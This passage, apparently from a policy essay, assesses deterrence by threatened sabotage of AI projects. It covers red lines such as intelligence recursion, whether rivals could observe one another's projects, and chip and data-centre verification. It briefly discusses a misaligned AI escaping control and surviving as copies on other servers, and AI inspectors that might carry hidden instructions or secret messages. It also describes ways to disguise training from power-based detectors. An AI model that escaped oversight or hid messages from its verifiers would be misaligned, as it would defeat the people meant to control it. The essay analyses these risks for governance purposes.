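The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk helps show when a temporary delay is worthwhile. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a nuclear standoff. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the first use of superintelligence, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare better. A MAIM standoff postpones the step risk of superintelligence while adding a state risk.

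Suppose, with invented figures, that building superintelligence now carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that each year of standoff carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic war. Ten years of waiting without any progress on safety would raise the total risk to about 28 percent. The delay would reduce the total risk only if it brought the risk from building superintelligence below about 11.5 percent. A race would carry its own risk of war, which would raise that threshold, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether racing or deterrence makes nuclear escalation more likely.

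They also argue that a long standoff could make AI more dangerous. Each state would want systems that could watch, restrain and prevail over its rivals, and so would have a reason to train AI to seek power. They concede that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and conclude that the net effect of deterrence on the risk from misaligned AI is unclear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is slightly more favourable, rating the risk of losing control as medium under mutual threats of sabotage, compared with high for an American race to superintelligence and low for an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are the judgement of its two authors, who favour the halt.

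How much the threat adds also depends on what leaders already believe. A leader who thinks recursion would probably end in disaster has a reason to avoid it without any threat. The threat is needed to restrain leaders who think the danger is exaggerated or that losing the race would be worse.

### Whether sabotage could cause an accident

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that people are unlikely to lose control of an AI unless it malfunctions. It counts misalignment, in which the AI acts on aims its makers did not intend, as a malfunction, along with "pure malfunction", such as a software failure in a system without such aims. If that is right, sabotage under MAIM could increase the risk of losing control, because a saboteur who corrupts a training run is trying to make the AI malfunction.

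The danger depends on the method of sabotage. If a saboteur cuts the power and the run stops, the developer has no finished model to lose control of. But quietly poisoning the training data while the run continues may leave the developer with a model that has hidden faults. The saboteur wants to make the model less capable, but cannot easily avoid also damaging the training that makes it follow instructions.

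A malfunction alone is not enough to cause a loss of control, and a badly damaged model may be too weak to do much harm. A developer that discovers the tampering may also check its next model more carefully, or it may skip checks to make up for lost time. Still, *Superintelligence Strategy* ranks methods on its escalation ladder by how strongly they would provoke a rival, so it puts covert corruption of a training run below an open attack on a power supply. Ranking the methods by accident risk might reverse that order.

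### Terrorists and escaped AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on nonproliferation to stop terrorists because deterrence requires an opponent who weighs consequences and wants to survive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes the same point about suicide terrorists, who have little to fear from retaliation, and concludes that defenders would have to block each dangerous technology. This argument rules out deterrence by punishment more clearly than deterrence by denial, because a group that knows it cannot obtain the chips or the model may give up even if it does not fear death.

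A government can also pursue nonproliferation through its power over its own companies, without threatening another state. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigning essay from 2026, reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company had to disable both.

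MAIM may still reduce terrorism indirectly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates misuse as a low risk under mutual threats of sabotage, presumably because the most dangerous capabilities would not exist for anyone to steal. But MAIM also calls for developers to leave their projects open to foreign spies, which may make the projects easier for others to steal from.

Deterrence has a more basic limit once an AI has escaped human control. Gunitsky argues that nuclear deterrence works because every country puts its own survival at risk. A misaligned AI has no territory, population or industry to lose, and no public to answer to. A threat to switch it off would work only if it foresaw the punishment and cared about its own survival, and copies on other servers might survive anyway. Gunitsky finds a closer parallel in how civilian governments control their armies. These governments need a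 powerful army but fear that it will turn on them, so they have to maintain their control continuously.

This does not refute MAIM, in which states threaten other governments before such an AI exists, but it does mean that deterrence has to succeed by then. After an escape, governments might use the same cyberweapons to shut down data centres, but they would be trying to contain the AI by force.

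Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with penalties larger than the offender's gain. The agreement would also include instructions for a future superintelligence on how to respond to the cheating that created it. The proposal depends on that system being roughly aligned with human values, so it offers little protection if control has already failed.

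### Four projects compared

A secret state project best fits MAIM's account of why states would act. Rivals would fear both that the state will succeed and that it will lose control of its AI, and secrecy would make them suspect the worst. They would also have less time to act than in any other case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says they must detect the project and respond within its "breakout time", the time the state needs to move secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If they discover the project too late, the threat of sabotage will have failed to prevent the accident or the bid for dominance.

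Rivals may lack a motive to sabotage a project that is careless but open. If a developer publishes its plans, lets foreign inspectors in and wants only to make money, but rushes its safety tests, rivals can see the project and could probably disrupt it, yet they have little reason to fear conquest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that even if the United States and China credibly renounced dominance, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. A rival would have grounds to threaten such a project if it took loss of control seriously, but otherwise it would probably copy the project.

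Rivals have even less reason to sabotage a developer that publishes an unsafe model, because they receive the model too and the developer gains no monopoly. They might still threaten the developer before release if they expected terrorists to use the model against them. But once people have downloaded the model, destroying the developer's data centre does not remove their copies. Protection then has to come from defences against particular attacks, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

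A joint project by allies would end the race among them and might let them share safety research. But the Action Fund presents "the U.S. and its allies" as the side that deters, and a rival outside the alliance could see their project as a larger bid for dominance. The members would also share the danger of an accident but could not credibly threaten to bomb or hack one another. If China joined too, the rival with the strongest reason to stop a reckless project would be a partner in it, and the project's safety would depend mainly on its own rules and inspectors.

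## What act would trigger sabotage

A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if the rival knows which act would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposed red line is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The term refines the older idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a single AI edits itself. In their example, an AI does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together design the next generation of AI.

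In theory, that is the labour of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which the whole process achieves only a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. This lower figure allows for delays that extra researchers can't remove, such as waiting for chips to run experiments. If each generation of AI arrived quickly and the gains did not level off, the recursion could become an "intelligence explosion".

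The proposed line depends on what a state does with its AI, regardless of what the AI can do. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This is more definite than a line at "AGI", which the paper rejects because AI systems excel at some tasks and fail at others, so there is no clear moment when AGI arrives. But the example doesn't set exact thresholds. Nobody has said whether 1,000 copies would count, or whether a project would count if people still did 5% of the work.

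### Small steps and ordinary skills

Critics doubt that a developer would cross this line at any identifiable moment. MIRI and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, both raise the problem of "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI expects AI's contribution to AI research to increase smoothly. Suppose a company first lets AI write its code, later lets it choose the experiments, and eventually lets it plan the next model. A manager approves every decision at first, then a sample of them, then only the budget. A rival might be certain that the final arrangement warranted sabotage, yet be unable to justify an attack over any single change that led to it.

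A company could also easily avoid the label "fully autonomous" by keeping one person to approve whatever the machines propose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same danger in military command, where human oversight can shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They also say that thorough human review would limit AI research to human speed. A developer in a hurry therefore has good reason to let the reviewer approve proposals without checking them. A more useful test would be whether human judgement still limits the pace of the work, though a foreign government would struggle to determine that.

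Another objection is that skill at AI research is hard to separate from skill at programming. MIRI argues that a developer who trains a model to lead the field in programming will probably improve its AI research as well, whether or not anyone intended it. CORE-Bench illustrates the overlap by testing whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Plenty of businesses would pay for a model with those skills, and so would a laboratory that wanted to automate its research.

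A line drawn at the capability would therefore cover many models that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete over. Drawing it at the use of the capability avoids this but leaves rivals less time to respond, because a state with a capable model and enough chips can begin a recursion by giving an order.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, through further training and "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. MIRI notes that even developers cannot fully predict these gains. A government's correct judgment that a rival's new model is harmless could therefore be out of date within months.

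### How much warning the line would give

The faster a recursion runs, the less time a rival can safely wait. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Suppose the leader starts a tenfold recursion while the follower continues at the ordinary pace. Each month the leader makes ten months of ordinary progress and the follower makes one, so the gap widens by nine months. The six-month lead grows to two years after two months, and to nine and a half years after a year.

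A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that a recursion is a bid for dominance because of this widening gap between states. On this view, the danger is one state pulling far ahead, and recursion is a sign of it. If states were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less incentive to sabotage each other.

MIRI objects that waiting for working automated researchers before responding means responding at the last possible moment. The "breakout" from acceptable automation to a decisive weapon may happen very quickly. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, David Abecassis, holds that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. They reply that it would take months to years under most projections, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it.

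They are probably right if the answer is years. Three months would be much tighter, because within that time a government would have to notice the recursion, convince its leaders, choose a method of sabotage and see it take effect. The reply also measures time from the start of full autonomy, when the rival may already be moving fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before anyone fully automated it. In the example above, a leader working at twice the ordinary pace would turn a six-month lead into eighteen months within a year, without crossing the proposed line.

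### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with an ambiguous line that states clarify through continuing talks, though they agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. Their main example is cyber-deterrence. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

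The cyberattack example shows that a threat can work without a precise threshold, but recursion involves a different kind of uncertainty. When a cyberattack blacks out several states, everyone knows that something has happened, and the doubt is about how the United States will respond. The same is true of American "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan, where MIRI identifies the implicit red line as a large-scale Chinese attack. With recursion, rivals may also be unsure whether the forbidden act has taken place. Mazarr's cases of Korea and Kuwait are a warning here.

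Stopping just below the line also leaves a state much closer to crossing it in AI than in cyberattacks on a power grid. Minor cyberattacks do little to bring a state closer to destroying the grid, but a state that automates nine-tenths of its AI research has come very close to a recursion, and it profits from the automation in the meantime. A state gives up little in peacetime by not attacking a rival's grid, while restraint in AI would mean giving up some of the most valuable uses of the technology.

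Hendrycks and Khoja's second analogy is with law. Statutes and judges use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly, and people still adjust their behaviour. They describe tax law as one of the few areas that avoids such standards, and they consider it particularly fragile. They have a point, because an exact rule encourages people to arrange their affairs just outside it. The company with one human approver does this, and a vaguer standard such as "meaningful human direction" would be harder to evade.

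But "reasonable" works in law because a judge with no stake in the dispute decides what it means in one case, and lawyers use that decision to predict the next. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would both interpret the standard and carry out the penalty. Mistakes could also be more serious than in a lawsuit over careless driving, because a government that misjudges its rival's tolerance might lose a data centre and have to decide whether to retaliate. Talks between governments could partly substitute for precedent if they covered particular projects and the governments recorded what each would accept. Until then, the legal analogy supports vague lines mainly between parties who already have a history of settling cases with each other.

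### Would a rival say that Anthropic had crossed the line?

The proposed line can be tested against AI companies' own figures from 2026. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

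Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaborative level or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* cautions that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work has its own risks.

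In September, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", which works under human direction. The company aims to have a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

The share of work that AI leads does not show how much faster the research goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after eleven weeks of investigation inside the company, provides better evidence on pace. On Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall acceleration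 and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

| | Recursion as the paper illustrates it | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs at work | 10,000 copies | About 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform |
| What each can do | World-class research at 100 times human pace | Most of a task from a general instruction, in 26 percent of the work |
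| Overall pace | Ten times faster | About twice as fast, on METR's estimate |
| Role of people | None | They direct and supervise the work |

A rival that applied the definition literally would conclude that neither company had crossed the line. Anthropic has more agents than the paper's illustration, but people still direct the research, and a doubling is far from a tenfold speed-up.

A suspicious rival could still make a case for sabotage. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor checked their actions before they ran, and only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. People could have read very little of this activity, but they also supervise the research in ways other than safety monitoring, so these figures do not prove that human control is nominal. The rival could add that the share of AI-led work had risen from almost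 nothing to a quarter in six months, and that it would be foolish to wait until AI led the rest.

Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold well short of full autonomy. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Even this simpler test has produced disagreement among people with access to the evidence:

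- The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.
- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
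- On November 9, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met it, judging by the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

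If a company and its invited examiners can differ by months over whether AI research has doubled in pace, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree on when that research became autonomous. Anthropic also relies on forecasts of future models, which can be a sensible reason for a company to tighten its precautions. The same approach would be troubling as a rule for sabotage, because a state that attacked on the basis of a forecast would be acting preventively.

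METR's estimate is uncertain. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

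The figures also affect how much warning rivals would have. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Because that year would start from AI-assisted research, a recursion would begin partway through it, and rivals would have only the remaining time to respond. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, but a government planning its defence could not ignore it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard both to detect in advance and to rule out.

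Better measures might give governments something more concrete to negotiate over. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise if companies buy computing power instead of hiring researchers. They also propose tracking whether human oversight keeps up. Such measures change gradually, so states would still have to choose a threshold and explain why a small increase past it justified sabotage.

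### Lines further back

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could add earlier lines with wider safety margins once they had the inspections to enforce them. A full regime built on such lines would be a different proposal from MAIM, but the candidate lines can still be compared simply as triggers.

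Using chip production as the trigger would give the longest warning, because a state with a new factory still has to make the chips, install them and train a model. It would also involve few sites, since the world depends on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips. But hospitals and banks use the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge Western countries to build chip factories at home as part of their advice on competitiveness. If new production were the red line, following that advice would trigger the sabotage they describe in their account of deterrence.

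A limit on the number of chips in one place would track the danger more closely. But it takes little account of what the chips are doing, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. The level would also be awkward to choose. A limit above the size of the largest existing data centres would permit everything that companies can do today, including Anthropic's 30,000 agents. If states set it lower, they would be demanding that a rival dismantle what it has already built, which is compellence and usually harder than deterrence.

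The size of a training run, measured by its total computation, is an attractive trigger because it is a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between computation and performance on standard benchmarks. But a cap on training would not cover the act they fear most, because the 10,000 researchers in their illustration are copies of a model that someone has already trained. A rival that monitored only the size of training runs would also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, where the pace of progress roughly doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

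Earlier lines therefore gain time by forbidding more of what states and companies want to do. MIRI accepts these restrictions, including a delay to some of the benefits of AI, because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues want most of that development to continue, which leads them towards a line that a rival could get very close to before anyone had grounds to act.

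## Whether rivals can see what they must judge

A red line cannot deter a state if its rivals cannot tell whether it has crossed the line. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold bases his criticism of MAIM on this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He finds the case for deterrence compelling but doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's AI projects well enough to make it work.

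A government with poor information can raise an alarm about a harmless project (a false positive) or miss a real bid for dominance (a false negative). In Arnold's example of a false positive, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare sabotage, when China is only about to launch a nationwide cloud computing service. A false negative could happen if American spies overlooked a powerful new model design.

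### Four obstacles to observation

Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold argues that these may be poor proxies for progress. A project could advance through a better algorithm, a new architecture or a way of learning from less data, without any new building visible to satellites.

Speed is another obstacle. Arnold cites Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, and doubts that espionage could detect one in time. Even if a recursion took months, governments would need time to believe what their analysts told them. Rehman recalls in an article for the Modern War Institute that British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters in the days and weeks after the first Soviet atomic test. But some senior officials would not accept that the American monopoly had ended until they saw further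 evidence. Rehman expects governments to have no equivalent of those filters for detecting superintelligence.

Development is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in Europe. He thinks China can still monitor its rivals more easily than they can monitor China, because Western companies guard their secrets badly while Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few limits on counterintelligence. Many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps American analysts, but Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released. If Arnold is right, the United States would make more mistakes than China and have more reason to assume the worst.

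The last obstacle Arnold describes is that spying can itself provoke a rival. A spy who copies a model to find out how capable it is has also stolen it, and the victim cannot be sure whether the purpose was inspection or theft. He expects both states to respond with secrecy, counterespionage, and perhaps false information that makes their projects look weaker than they are. Intelligence agencies already spy on each other, but a government will probably tolerate less spying once it believes that a stolen secret could decide who dominates the world.

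### The DeepSeek surprise

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed the model matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost and attributed this partly to better algorithms. According to Arnold, the release shocked financial markets, the technology industry and "possibly even the US intelligence community".

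The "possibly" is needed because Arnold relies on The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article that infers a lack of warning because senior officials in two administrations said they were surprised. The same article concedes that much of the agencies' work is classified, and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. There were also public clues, as Chinese media had described the company's pursuit of AGI in 2023 and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities.

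There is better evidence about what officials expected. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, told the story in an account reported by The Washington Times (2025). Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. The estimate was therefore accurate, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had closed the gap.

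The US government also struggled to judge DeepSeek's model once it was public, a problem that better spying would not have solved. The policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress that the initial American reaction depended entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of the model's capabilities, because the government lacked the technical expertise to produce its own quickly.

Even the number of chips remained unclear. CSET reports that DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released just before R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, while SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel put the company's total stock at 20,000 or more. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports of tens of thousands of chips subject to American export restrictions. These figures are compatible, since a company need not use all its chips for one training run, but each would give an analyst a very different impression of the project. By June 2025, The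 Japan Times (2025) was describing a growing conviction in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities were less impressive than they had seemed and owed much to American technology.

The episode supports Arnold's worry about false negatives, but it is a less clear example of algorithmic surprise than he suggests, because outsiders may have underestimated DeepSeek's algorithms, its hardware or both. They also found out about R1 because DeepSeek published it, which a state secretly seeking dominance would not do.

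### Why most alarms could be false

False alarms are a serious problem even for fairly good analysts if real bids for dominance are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of rival programmes are bids for dominance, and that analysts flag 80 percent of the bids and 10 percent of everything else. Out of 2,000 programmes, 100 would be bids, and the analysts would flag 80 of them. They would also flag 190 of the 1,900 harmless programmes. Only 80 of their 270 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be true.

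If site inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, the analysts would flag only 19 harmless programmes, and about 81 percent of their alarms would be true. They could also reduce false alarms without inspections by demanding stronger evidence before flagging a programme. Under the table's assumptions, this stricter standard would catch half of the bids and flag 2 percent of the harmless programmes.

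| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying alone | 80 | 190 | 30% | 20 |
| Spying with a stricter standard | 50 | 38 | 57% | 50 |
| Spying and inspection | 80 | 19 | 81% | 20 |

The stricter standard protects harmless projects but misses more of the dangerous ones. Inspection avoids that tradeoff in this example, but it doesn't help find the 20 bids the analysts miss, which are probably the best hidden.

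No government has 2,000 rival programmes to watch, but one might make 2,000 separate assessments of a few programmes over several years. The result also depends heavily on the first assumption, the share of programmes that are bids. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would lower that share and make each alarm less trustworthy. If only 1 percent of programmes were bids, about 7 percent of alarms would be true without inspection, and about 45 percent with it.

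Even with poor intelligence, the threat could still be fairly effective, though most of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects. Leaders considering a bid face an 80 percent chance of being flagged if they make one and a 10 percent chance if they don't. If rivals sabotage whatever they flag, that difference is a strong reason to hold back. It also satisfies Schelling's condition that the harm must depend on what the target does.

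### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of rivals' AI projects, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone for information.

MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular. A state can credibly threaten to sabotage any project that crosses a red line only if it can detect the crossing. The threat is supposed to get rivals to admit inspectors, but if the state needs inspectors to detect the crossing, it can't make a credible threat until they have been admitted.

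MIRI suggests that a state unable to detect a recursion could try to force transparency by threatening targets it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets outside AI. MIRI thinks such a threat would be unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail. It adds that anyone relying on transparency obtained by coercion would have to scrutinise it very closely. The threat would also be compellence rather than deterrence, because it would demand that rivals open up their work.

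Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason. They argue that deterrence gives states that reason, and that it can begin with each state's own spies and cyberweapons.

In the invented figures, a government with a harmless programme has a 10 percent chance of being flagged, and inspection would cut that to 1 percent. Deterrence could therefore give it a reason to admit inspectors even if it dislikes them, a reason that a government making a bid would not have. Rough intelligence could be enough to support a rough threat, and fear of a mistaken attack could then lead governments with harmless programmes to admit inspectors, whose findings would make the threat more precise.

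That answers the charge of strict circularity, but it assumes that spies do much better than guesswork from the start. This is plausible for an enormous new data centre but doubtful for a recursion, which could begin inside an already known one. The answer also assumes that a state fears a mistaken attack more than the harms of inspection. Inspectors might learn trade secrets, and they would certainly learn the layout of a site that their own government might later want to disable. An innocent state could refuse them for those reasons, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt.

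### Finding the chips

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described the research on verification as "early yet promising". A year later, researchers understood how to find large data centres much better than how to find small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods for tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and supervising those already under inspection. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first if developers came to need less computing power.

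Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because its cooling equipment is visible. A smaller one may look like any other building. The research organisation Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their corporate owners, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this leaves hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner.

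Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and informants to the public record. Private researchers have also covered China in some detail. According to The Washington Times, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project published the addresses, computing capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres in June 2025, including one about 30 yards under water.

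A state that wanted to hide a data centre could build it under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be technically feasible there, though only in demanding conditions. Satellites could probably follow the construction, especially if investigators were also tracking the supply of parts. The finished site would be much harder to find, although maintenance work might reveal it. A converted mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because lorries and commuting staff attract no attention there.

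A project could also be divided among many small sites. A dozen or so sites, each with fewer than 10,000 H100s, could together supply the 100,000 in that example, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests relying more on people in such cases. A scattered project would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk, and inspectors could still use records of who had handled each chip.

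Those records would be easiest to keep if they began at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a few factories to their data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this would be more effective than searching for undeclared sites. But tracking new chips cannot account for the millions that companies have already sold, so states would need declarations and searches to cover those.

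A chip could also help confirm its own location. In one design, it answers a coded query from a server at a known place, and the delay in the reply limits how far away it can be. In mid-2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure on-chip tracking was at least two years away. That left physical inspection as the only dependable method in the meantime, and neither method shows what the chip is computing.

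### Telling what the chips are doing

A data centre's power use offers a clue to the work it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Inference, in which a trained model answers requests, has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The detector needs only a simple meter on the building's power cable, and inspectors could seal the meter against tampering.

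Researchers tested the detector on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be doing inference. When the operators did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, each site would still produce about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Combining a full day's readings worked much better. Even when operators used the best disguise the researchers could find, the detector caught at least 87 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

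The disguise succeeded by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but in small training experiments it forced the operator to use 93 to 267 percent more computing power to reach the same result. That added burden is useful to a verifier even when detection fails.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the detector, and they have not yet tested it on readings from a real data centre. The detector also suits a limit on training better than MAIM's main red line, because artificial researchers would do much of their work through inference, which a meter could not distinguish from serving customers. They would eventually have to train a successor, but a company with only human researchers would also have to train new models, so a training run would not show which kind of researcher was behind it.

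Sensors closer to the chips reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables, taking ten million readings a second, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Another team used the chip's built-in counters and identified training 98.2 percent of the time, but when the researchers disguised the work, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Inspectors who rely on these counters must also trust hardware that the operator controls.

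This research is still at the laboratory stage. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) took measurements on only one type of Nvidia chip, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) was still developing a similar approach in November 2026. A verifier would need very extensive access to attach a probe to every chip.

On-site inspection requires fewer new methods, because nuclear inspectors have long used tamper-evident cameras and checked that buildings match their declared designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes doing both at data centres, where the design checks would help rule out hidden rooms full of chips. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's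 draft treaty, would keep inspectors at declared sites continuously and have operators switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The main obstacle is political, since rivals would have to let one another into their data centres.

Even investigators whom a company welcomes may struggle to interpret what they find. METR, for example, investigated inside Anthropic and could still give only a wide range for how much AI research there had accelerated. A foreign inspector who wanted to know whether people or machines were directing the research would have to read internal messages, code and experimental plans, which are also the documents a spy would most like to steal.

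Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI inspectors to avoid this problem. An AI inside the data centre would examine the code and commands, then report only whether the project complied with the agreement. Unlike a human inspector, who cannot forget a valuable algorithm after reading it, the AI could delete everything except its verdict. They call the idea "speculative", and Arnold objects that states cannot rely on an observation tool that may not exist until after AI has passed the dangerous thresholds. The AI could judge only the files it received, and both governments would have to trust that it contained no hidden instructions and that its verdict carried no secret message.

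None of these checks would reliably reveal a new algorithm before anyone used it at scale. A few researchers could develop one with a small number of chips, and its description might fit in a short document. A rival would probably have to hear about it from someone involved, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes alongside cameras and satellites.

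## Whether sabotage can stop an AI project

A government that correctly identifies a rival's bid for dominance must still be able to stop it. MIRI noted in April 2025 that nobody had yet seen states sabotage each other's AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. These attacks have often caused delays, but it is much harder to find one that permanently stopped a government determined to have the bomb.

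### China, Iraq and Syria

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American debate over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s to show that a frightened government will consider attacking a rival's programme. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing strikes and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials discussed preventive military action with senior Taiwanese officials. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

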